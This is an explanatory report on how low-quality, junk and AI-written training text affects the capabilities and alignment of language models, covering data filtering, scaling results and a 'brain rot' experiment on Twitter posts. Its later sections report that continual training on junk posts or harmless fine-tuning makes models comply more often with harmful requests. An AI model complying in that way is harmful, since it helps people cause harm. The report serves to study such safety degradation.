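# How declining training data quality affects the alignment and the capabilities of language models

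## What data quality and alignment mean, and whether training data is getting worse

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Most of that text comes from the public web, which contains spam, errors, abuse and a growing amount of writing by other language models. Data quality loosely means how well a text serves as training material. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want, including whether it tells the truth, flatters people or helps them do harm. Training on poor text generally makes models less capable. It is harder to measure whether it also makes them less honest or more harmful, and whether the two kinds of damage occur together.

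### From web page to assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. The largest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining. Midtraining followed, with the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on people's or models' preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces whatever succeeded.

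A base model is one that has been through pretraining but not post-training. It continues whatever text it is given and doesn't consistently answer or refuse requests. Pretraining is expensive, so researchers who want to test the effects of bad text often start with a finished model and give it more next-token training on new text. This is called continual pretraining.

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each step. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7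 billion. The team then sorted these by topic and quality score and sampled 3.15 billion for the training mix, about one in eighty of the original documents. Many of the discarded documents were duplicates or pages in other languages, not bad text.

A quality filter is any rule or classifier that decides which documents stay. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how the classifier kind works. The developer collects a small set of trusted documents and a sample of ordinary web pages, converts each document into a list of numbers, and fits a simple statistical model to tell the two groups apart. Every page on the web then gets a score, and the developer keeps the top fraction. If the classifier were perfect, the score of a document $x$ would be

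$$s(x) = \frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x) + p_L(x)}$$

where $p_H$ is how common such a document is in the trusted set and $p_L$ how common it is on the ordinary web. A page therefore scores high when it looks more like the trusted set than like everything else. Nothing in the formula checks whether the page is true or decent.

Developers choose the cut-off. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small open model, kept pages that scored at least 3 on a 0-to-5 scale of "educational value", about a quarter of the candidates. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three scorers of this type on 100,000 web pages, before and after a language model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia with instructions to change only the presentation. Depending on the scorer, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at the same cut-off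 of 3, so these scores partly measure style.

### Five things that go by the name of low quality

"Low quality" covers at least five kinds of text, and a study of one says little about the others.

- Noise is text with random damage: scrambled words, encoding errors, stray characters. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) defines quality in its simplest version as one minus the share of corrupted tokens, so a dataset with 10% corrupted tokens has a quality of 0.9. That definition has no place for a fluent lie.
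- Junk is text that is trivial, garbled or written to catch attention, without being false or harmful in itself. Clickbait is the standard example.
- Falsehood is a wrong statement, often in excellent prose.
- Toxicity is insult, threat, hatred and abuse. A toxic text can be fluent and even accurate.
- Model-written text differs from the rest by its origin and not by any fault.

These kinds of low-quality data overlap (a model can write toxic clickbait), but removing them takes different tools. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) lists quality filtering, deduplication and toxicity filtering as separate steps. A false medical article written in an encyclopedic tone could pass all three.

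Text that a classifier scores as low quality differs from text corrupted by noise. Nait Saada and colleagues built two series of datasets, each running from better to worse. In the first, they scrambled the word order of a growing share of documents. Models trained on the cleaner versions mostly predicted the dirtier versions better than models trained on the dirtier versions did, though completely unscrambled text was an exception. In the second, they ranked real web pages by classifier score, and this pattern did not appear. The classifier's scores seem to depend more on similarity of style and subject than on damage to the text.

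Bad text can also affect a model in different ways. *K2-Horizon* treats every token as a label for the text before it, so "2+2=5" contains one wrong label among many right ones. Junk and most toxic text change which texts the model sees without changing the labels, which statisticians call covariate shift. Falsehoods change what follows a given text, which is called conditional shift. Random noise inside a sentence also produces wrong labels, but these errors vary and partly cancel out, whereas a popular myth repeats the same wrong label. Token for token, falsehoods should therefore affect what a model asserts more than noise does.

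### Testing capability and alignment

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. An alignment property is how it tends to behave, whatever it can do. The most basic measure of capability is prediction loss, the average surprise of the model at text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. Loss is smooth and takes little compute to measure, but it averages over all the tokens, so forgetting one rare fact barely changes it. It also depends on the test text, and it can disagree with other measures of capability. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered more strictly, their small models generally got better at school science questions, but for most of the trusted sets, loss on the trusted text itself first fell and then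 rose.

MMLU, the most familiar benchmark of knowledge, has about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. Its main weakness is that its questions leak into training data. The *K2-Horizon* team found 117,227 matches with MMLU items in its training data, spread over some 66,000 documents, and its search could not catch paraphrased or translated questions. Small models also tend to score at the guessing rate of 25%, so bad data cannot lower their scores any further. Scores can change sharply between measurements, too. One of the K2 models lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, at one point in midtraining and had recovered by the next measurement, with no matching jump in loss.

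The alignment tests have weaknesses of their own.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. It measures truthfulness, which is how often a model's statements are true. It does not measure honesty, which is whether a model says what it represents as true, because it cannot distinguish an ignorant model from a lying one. A model that declines to answer also counts as truthful. The *K2-Horizon* team used TruthfulQA as one of 13 benchmarks for choosing its data mix and averaged its scores with those from mathematics and coding tests, so readers can easily mistake it for a capability test.

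RealToxicityPrompts consists of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each one, and an automatic classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. Such classifiers make mistakes, especially with dialect and harmless mentions of minorities. The test also doesn't measure how an assistant treats the person it is talking to, because the model is only continuing text.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In a typical test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, adding the user's wrong opinion the second time, and count how often the answer changes. A model that was only guessing will change its answer easily, so the test partly measures knowledge. The test also misses sycophancy where there is no answer key, such as praise for a bad business plan.

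To measure how readily a model helps with harm, researchers send it a list of dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils. Counting refusals doesn't show whether the answers would be useful to a criminal, since a weak model may agree and then produce nonsense. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score. The count means little for a base model, which never learned to refuse.

All four depend partly on ability. A loss of capability can look like a change in alignment, or hide one.

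### What it means to respond "differently"

The same bad text could affect alignment and capability differently. It could move them in opposite directions, for example by making a model more toxic but also better at some task. It could also move both in the same direction, but affect one at a smaller amount than the other. For example, a share of bad text too small to measurably change a model's MMLU score might still change how the model behaves.

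They could also depend differently on the size of the model. Even for capability alone, the best data mix may change with size. *K2-Horizon* reports that in runs with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a mix heavy in question-and-answer text got the best average score, 40.5, and a mix heavy in web text got the worst, 36.6. For a model of about 31 billion parameters, the team projected the reverse, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the question-and-answer mix, and it switched to the web-heavy mix based on those projections. A finding about honesty in a small model could reverse in the same way.

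The fourth possibility is that post-training repairs one kind of damage but not the other, so a result for a base model may not hold for the post-trained model that people use.

Comparing the sizes of two effects is hard because a percentage point on one test is not worth the same as a point on another. Even on MMLU alone, a drop from 70% to 65% removes a ninth of a model's margin over guessing, while a drop from 30% to 25% removes all of it. The tests also differ in precision. For a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, and about 0.4 on MMLU, which has 14,000. A two-point change may therefore well be chance on TruthfulQA but probably is not on MMLU. Comparing each change with the normal spread between repeated runs is safer, as is measuring how much bad text it takes to produce a clear change on each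 test.

Studies of junk data also need the right comparison group, because further training on any plain text can weaken the behavior taught in post-training. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of dangerous requests, but only 70% after further training on junk. (These numbers are invented.) If the same assistant refuses 75% after training on the same amount of good text, the junk accounts for only five of the 25 points lost. The control therefore has to be a second copy of the original assistant, trained on the same number of tokens of better text. Ideally the better text also covers the same subjects, since a filter that selects for quality tends to select for topic too.

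*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how strict such matching can be. It trains two models on exactly the same set of tokens, which includes written reflections added to training documents. One model is trained on the reflections from the beginning and the other only in midtraining, so any difference between them comes from timing, not content.

### Is the raw material declining?

There are good recent numbers for one of the five kinds. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

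The growth is uneven. The researchers ranked websites by centrality, or how many well-linked sites link to them. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages and make up 90% of all domains. It was about 6% on government and university pages.

Programs that detect AI text make many mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that models wrote. Visokay and colleagues corrected for this by measuring both kinds of error. For false alarms they ran the detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when the web held almost no such text and nearly every flag had to be wrong. For misses they used collections of text whose origin was known. With a single detector the correction would be

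$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages as AI-generated and caught roughly 72% of fully AI-generated English text in the labelled collections. If it flagged 25% of new pages, correcting for both error rates would put the AI-generated share at about 30%. The full model makes this correction separately for pages of different language, length, centrality and domain type, and adds a second detector for English.

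The published margin of error is narrow (22.9% to 24.4%), but the real uncertainty is probably wider. The main detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages, a figure measured on a single collection of text from 2023-era models. According to the researchers' own fit, the second detector did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on the main detector. However, the biases they could identify, such as counting any machine text from before 2022 as a false alarm, push the estimate down.

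*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reached a similar result by classifying whole websites, combining detector scores from fifteen pages of each. It found that 20.9% of the sites sampled from January to July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. It used the same detector that did badly for Visokay and colleagues, but applied it to cleaned-up pages of continuous prose and judged many pages together. This method mislabelled only 0.12% of human-written test sites.

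These findings don't show that training sets are getting worse, because developers select a small part of the web and can keep using old snapshots. The web text in *Olmo 3* ends in December 2024, when around 11% of pages contained AI text, based on the growth rates above. But filtering for quality does not necessarily remove AI text. He and Govindan's figure of one site in five covers only pages that had already passed rules designed for cleaning training data. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so it may well give fluent machine prose a high score. Neither study of the web measured how much AI-written text remains in a finished training set.

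AI-written text is not necessarily bad either. The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished. *K2-Horizon* deliberately used about 10 trillion tokens of model-written text in pretraining, mostly without checking whether the answers were right, and its models compete with strong open models of their size. The known danger is model collapse, in which rare content disappears as models train on the output of earlier models. Much of the work in *K2-Horizon* went into keeping the text varied, because its generator could be repetitive. For example, 73% of the programming exercises it wrote ended with "Good luck!"

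## Random noise and unfiltered web text: how much capability survives

Developers filter web text because, for the same amount of computation, models trained on the better pages are usually more capable. But filtering also shrinks the supply. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, and the largest K2 model processed about four times that many in pretraining. A developer who runs out of filtered text before running out of computing power can repeat the good pages or add back some of the rejected ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested what happens when all of the rejected pages are added back.

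### The unfiltered web against five filters

Training on all of Common Crawl many times over was far beyond the researchers' budget, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy that ends before 2023. They then ran five filters on the sample. Each filter therefore keeps about the same fraction of the sample as it would of the full crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
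|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

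Across all their experiments they trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, for many different lengths of time, usually passing over the same text again and again. They judged each dataset $D$ by the best loss that any of these runs reached:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\ell$ the loss on test text. The formula measures how much anyone could get out of a body of text with unlimited computing power, whereas most developers have to work within a limit. The test text came from collections of cleaned English web pages, educational web pages, and text written by a language model.

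For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool gave a higher loss than the four milder filters at every training length up to 100 billion tokens, and the curves showed no sign of crossing. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool started out behind but ended up ahead of all five filtered sets, and the crossing came earlier in larger models. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Scores on three easy benchmarks of school science, physical common sense and social situations followed roughly the same pattern, with a lot more noise.

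This comparison sets a large messy dataset against small clean ones. DCLM-Baseline filtering leaves only 14 million tokens of the sample, so a 10-billion-token training run repeats every page about 700 times, and a model learns little from a page after that many passes. Mohri and colleagues partly checked for this by using 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training, but it was nearly seven times larger. The experiment shows that a model can learn something from the rejected pages that it doesn't learn from more passes over the good ones. It does not show that a messy page is worth as much as a clean one, and the filtered sets were better at low budgets.

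Not all the rejected pages were junk. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, so some of the pool's advantage may come from ordinary pages in other languages.

### Adding gibberish and scrambled pages

The researchers made two kinds of junk text to test. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words within each page. They added this text to the pool in increasing amounts. The largest amount of shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool, so intact pages made up only about a tenth of the mix.

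Shuffled pages hurt the 15-million-parameter model at every dose. But at 330 million parameters, every mix with shuffled pages except the eightfold one predicted normal text better than the pool alone did after about 11 billion training tokens. The eightfold mix was still improving when its run ended at 100 billion tokens, and the researchers expect that it would have overtaken the pool with more training.

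Scrambled text could help because these pages came from outside the pool and so contained new information, though in damaged form. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris", for example, leaves "France" and "Paris" on the same page. The random strings are a better test of pure noise because they contain no information. Models trained with them came close to the clean result, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. At 20%, the strings even helped slightly, which the researchers attribute either to mild protection against memorising the pool or to the strings accidentally resembling real text.

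The clean text stayed in place throughout. Nait Saada and colleagues instead scrambled documents already in their dataset, so good text disappeared as noise increased, which may be why noise mostly hurt their models. Even when no clean text is lost, adding eight times as much scrambled text means that about eight-ninths of the computation goes into learning from scrambled pages, and the model must train much longer to reach the same point.

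The researchers did find one lasting kind of damage. With shuffled pages at twice the size of the pool, the model lost its advantage at predicting the first token of a document. At that point the model has no evidence of whether the page is scrambled, but after a few words it does and can adjust. They consider the damage unimportant in practice, since nearly every use of a language model involves more than a few tokens. The damage also fits their explanation of why junk does so little harm elsewhere.

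### Why large models can absorb junk

The suggested explanation is that a large enough model has the capacity to process bad text in components that hardly interact with those that handle good text. A small model lacks that capacity, so it must use the same components for both.

They prove a version of this for a very simple model, which turns an input into an output by a linear map of rank $r$. The rank is the number of independent patterns the map can represent. The data come from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The lowest error the model can reach is then

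$$\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{\rho}^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots, \sigma_\rho$ are the strengths of the $\rho$ patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, and the noise is the part of the output that no model could predict. The model learns the $r$ strongest patterns, and each pattern it doesn't learn adds to its error. Suppose the data contain two useful patterns of strength 3 and 1 and a junk pattern of strength 2. A model of rank 2 learns the stronger useful pattern and the junk but misses the weaker useful one. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk doesn't increase its error.

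Transformers are not linear, and real web pages don't divide into tasks with no overlap, so the proof shows only that the mechanism is possible. The experimental results are consistent with this mechanism, but the researchers did not examine their models for separate components.

The explanation also implies a limit. Gibberish and shuffled pages are covariate shift, since they don't change the right continuation of a normal sentence. Mohri and colleagues expect conditional shift, which does change it, to be different, but they did not test this. If a model reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, it should learn the wrong capital. The false sentence begins exactly like the true one, so unless something earlier on the page distinguishes them, the model cannot send the two through different components, and extra capacity doesn't help.

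To estimate how common such pages are, they took questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam benchmark, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Medical genetics had the worst ratio, averaging 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones per question. World religions averaged 5.89 supporting pages and no contradicting ones. Most matching pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer. This is mildly reassuring about exam facts, but the search was small and favoured subjects with very rare keywords. Popular misconceptions are likely to be much more common elsewhere.

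A second small model in the same paper shows when filtering would help with wrong answers. Assume that a trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. If a share $p$ of those examples is correct, and a filter keeps a fraction $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the filter lowers the loss on that question by

$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{f}{t}\right)$$

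In an invented example, a filter keeps wrong examples half as often as correct ones. If 90% of the examples are already correct, filtering raises that share to only about 95%. If 40% are correct, it raises the share to about 57%. A filter that keeps both kinds equally often doesn't change the share at all, however many errors the data contain. Many quality classifiers may come close to this, because they respond largely to style and subject. A filter can even make the data worse if it removes nearly all the pages on a subject, including the correct ones.

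### How much computation it would take

The point at which training on the unfiltered pool beats training on text selected by the RefinedWeb filter depends heavily on the pool's size. A model with one billion parameters reached it after about one pass when the pool held 670 million tokens, about three passes at 2 billion, and roughly ten at 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters reached it on the smallest pool, but the researchers estimate that it never would on the largest. So a larger pool requires both a larger model and longer training before filtering stops helping.

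Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the data. Both estimates put the point at which no filter beats RefinedWeb near $10^{30}$ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so four passes at that budget would train a model with around 170 trillion parameters.

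Current models use far less compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, which is at least 10,000 times below the projected crossing point. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification on Twitter relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the note points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. Even the training run of $10^{29}$ operations that Mohri and colleagues cite as a forecast for 2030 would be ten times too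 small to reach the crossing point.

The projection is shaky, partly because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool in the experiments. In some runs with very many passes, the loss began to rise again, so the curves might never cross for some combinations of model and data. RefinedWeb is also a fairly mild filter, and the projection doesn't cover stricter ones. Duplicates may be a bigger problem, because a small random sample of the web contains few of them, while in *Olmo 3* three-quarters of the documents that passed the simple rules were duplicates. The researchers don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but they did not test this. Better training methods could move the threshold in either direction, depending on whether they help models learn more from messy text or from repeated clean text.

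Filtering still helps at today's compute budgets, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to help wherever computation is scarce. Their results indicate that the main reason to filter ordinary junk is to save computation, since letting too much through wastes processing time more than it damages the model's abilities. The best filter should also get looser as compute budgets grow.

### When junk crowds out facts

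Average loss can hide the disappearance of particular facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts directly by training models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because they had made up every fact, they could calculate how many bits of this information a model had stored. Without junk data in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

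In the next experiment, junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once, so the model had almost no chance of learning them. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, and training took eight times as long. Even so, the amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of up to 20.

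More training reduced the shortfall to a factor of 3 when the useful facts appeared 300 times, 1.5 at 600 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000. These figures are relative to a clean run with only 100 appearances, so a model that saw each fact ten times as often, in a run 80 times as long, still knew slightly less. Compared with a clean run of 1,000 appearances, the loss works out to a factor of about 2.6.

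The junk biographies did serious harm even though none contradicted a useful one, which makes this another case of covariate shift. This is probably because random letters are easy to tell apart from useful text, whereas junk biographies have the same form as useful ones and contain new facts that training pushes the model to learn. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm, presumably because the model learned about them quickly and then had little left to learn from the junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss of stored knowledge at 100 appearances per fact shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 appearances, models trained with the token stored as much as models trained without junk at 100 appearances.

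The model learned during training, without being told, that text after the token was worth remembering. The researchers suggest that developers could get a similar effect by starting each web page with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org, which takes little extra work because crawlers already record the address. The benefit would probably be smaller on the real web, since few websites are entirely useful or entirely junk.

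These results qualify the finding that large models tolerate junk data. Mohri and colleagues trained their models for as long as needed and measured average loss, so a model trained with junk could match one trained on clean data and still lack many facts that appear only rarely in its training data. Widely repeated facts should be much less affected.

### How filters change the returns to scale

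Small experiments are the usual way to choose a filter, and they can mislead. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 with filters and 9 with rewriting by a language model, and trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on them. For each version they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

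$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set how high the loss starts, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly it falls with more parameters or data. The loss cannot fall below $E$.

Earlier work had found that changing a model's design mostly moves the scaling-law coefficients. Changing the data also moved the exponents, so the curves for different datasets often crossed, and the best dataset for a small model could be worse for a large one. Stricter filtering did not steadily improve the exponents. Removing offensive pages made loss fall faster with model size, but then removing garbled text made it fall more slowly. Keeping only pages with a high PageRank, a measure of how well other pages link to them, did not help.

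Removing duplicates had by far the clearest benefit. Removing exact copies left 83% of the data and, according to the fitted curves, cut the computation needed to reach a given loss about 100-fold. Removing near-copies as well increased the reduction to about 300-fold. These figures are probably less reliable than they appear, because small errors in such fits become large errors in projected computation. In one comparison, the fitted loss floor $E$ varied from 0.05 to 0.50 between datasets, although it should depend mainly on the test text. But even a tenfold reduction would be a reason to remove duplicates from an otherwise unfiltered crawl.

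These studies all measured capability, not alignment. Ardalani and colleagues include factuality, fairness and safety among the possible meanings of text quality, but they measured only loss. Mohri and colleagues measured loss and three benchmarks, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored facts. None of them tested whether their models were honest, produced abuse or expressed different values. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, a difference that Kaplan's post attributes to reinforcement learning.

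The capacity explanation also suggests that a model's behaviour may degrade more than its loss does. If a large model handles abusive forum posts in separate components, it has still learned to write them. Tests on clean web pages and educational texts would rarely activate those components, but a user's question might.

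## Popular junk from social media: reasoning, safety and personality measured together

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained models on posts from Twitter/X, then tested each model's reasoning and behaviour. They hypothesised that training on trivial, attention-grabbing posts does lasting harm to a language model, as heavy use of social media supposedly does to people.

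### Two kinds of junk and their controls

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition, M1 (here called "popular junk"), uses engagement. Its junk posts are short (up to about 30 tokens) and popular (a popularity count above 500), while its control posts are longer than 100 tokens and have a popularity of zero. The second definition, M2 (here called "shallow junk"), uses content. A GPT model sorted posts with a prompt that listed clickbait, conspiracy theories, spam, very brief posts without substance and boasts about exotic holidays as junk, and well-sourced or thoughtful posts as high quality. The prompt also counted misinformation as junk, so shallow junk includes some falsehoods.

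Each set of posts held 1.22 million tokens. The researchers continued pretraining four models on them for three passes: Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They also trained on mixtures of junk and control text. They then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because continual pretraining had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

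The largest K2 model processed more than ten million times as many tokens in pretraining as this experiment used. The experiment therefore resembles updating a finished model with a small batch of new posts, and Xing and colleagues say they did not aim to simulate pretraining from scratch.

To test reasoning, the researchers asked the models to think step by step through ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used RULER to test whether the models could find and combine information in a long text. For safety, they sent the models harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. They then rescaled the ratings so that 100 is the worst. The risk score is an average rating, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that the model fulfilled 60% of the requests.

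### How much of the damage comes from the junk

The control runs separate the effect of further training (control minus start) from the effect of the junk itself (junk minus control). For Llama 3 8B the split looks like this:

| Test | Kind of junk | Start | Control | Junk | Effect of further training | Added effect of junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (higher is better) | Popular | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | −5.1 | −14.9 |
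| | Shallow | 77.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 | −0.6 | −8.9 |
| RULER (higher is better) | Popular | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | −4.2 | −18.7 |
| | Shallow | 93.9 | 93.8 | 86.2 | −0.1 | −7.6 |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | Popular | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | +6.6 | +20.8 |
| | Shallow | 61.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | +22.4 | +0.6 |
| HH-RLHF risk (lower is better) | Popular | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 | +6.2 | +7.4 |
| | Shallow | 57.2 | 61.8 | 70.2 | +4.6 | +8.4 |

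Popular junk accounts for about three-quarters of the loss in both reasoning and safety on AdvBench. Shallow junk accounts for nearly all of the loss in reasoning, but almost none of the increase in AdvBench risk. Risk rose 23 points after training on shallow posts, but it rose nearly as much in the control run, which used thoughtful posts.

However, this last result depends on the safety test. On HH-RLHF, a set of people's attempts to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour, shallow junk accounts for about two-thirds of the added risk. AdvBench may also have had little room to show more damage, since the control model already scored 83.8 and no model in the study scored above 90.6.

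The starting model had the same Alpaca fine-tuning as the others, so Alpaca alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on Alpaca made several chat models more harmful, including Llama 3.1 8B. The starting model's score of 61.4 is therefore likely to be worse than that of the model Meta released, and the table probably understates the total loss of safety. Alpaca may also affect a model differently once the posts have weakened its refusals.

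Fine-tuning on harmless text can make an assistant more willing to help with harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless examples. The model still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but it had become more inclined to comply. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that some training examples do much more of this damage than others. The most damaging examples require the largest changes to the model's parameters and pull the model back towards its behaviour before post-training. Tweets look very unlike an assistant's answers, so they may well require large changes, though the brain rot experiment did not measure this.

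The effect of further training also varies, since the two control sets raised AdvBench risk by very different amounts. Xing and colleagues trained Llama on two more sets with the same number of tokens. They used C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, to measure the effect of further training alone, and a random sample of tweets to check whether the result depended on using long, unpopular posts as the control.

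| Text used for training | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Popular junk did the most harm on every test, which is good evidence that it is worse than ordinary text. The size of the effect is much less certain because it depends on the comparison. Popular junk added 20.8 points of AdvBench risk compared with long, unpopular posts, 13.6 compared with web pages, and 5.7 compared with random posts. The long, unpopular posts were the original control, but they were an unusual sample of Twitter, since only 1.3% of the posts collected were longer than 100 tokens. A developer who scraped the site without selecting posts would get data closer to the random posts, and would still see most of the safety loss.

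### Short posts, popular posts and mixtures

Popular junk differs from its control in both length and popularity, and the researchers tested each property separately. In their one small collection of tweets, shortness did more harm to safety, while popularity did more harm to reasoning. Selecting only for shortness raised AdvBench risk from 61.2 to 89.8, whereas selecting only for popularity raised it from 64.8 to 71.2. On ARC-Challenge, short posts lowered the score by 10.0 points and popular posts lowered it by 16.6.

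The model trained on long posts of any popularity scored 61.2 on AdvBench, about the same as the starting model, so further training evidently doesn't always weaken refusals.

The mixtures point to another possible difference, in how reasoning and safety respond to the share of popular junk. As that share rose from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, Llama's ARC-Challenge score fell gradually, from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. Its AdvBench risk barely changed at 20% junk, rising from 68.0 to 68.6, then jumped to 89.0 at 50% and stayed near that level at 80% (90.6) and 100% (88.8). At 50% junk, the model showed all of the added risk but only about a fifth of the eventual loss in reasoning, so a developer who tracked only the reasoning score would have seen little reason for concern.

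The other models don't show the same jump. For Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvBench risk at the same five doses was 43.2, 43.0, 54.2, 61.0 and 44.4, so pure junk was hardly worse than no junk. Such erratic results suggest that the score can move by ten points or more for reasons that have little to do with the share of junk.

The next table gives the added effect of pure popular junk, relative to the control, for all four models.

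| Model | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 | +7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −4.5 | −4.3 | +1.2 | +10.8 |
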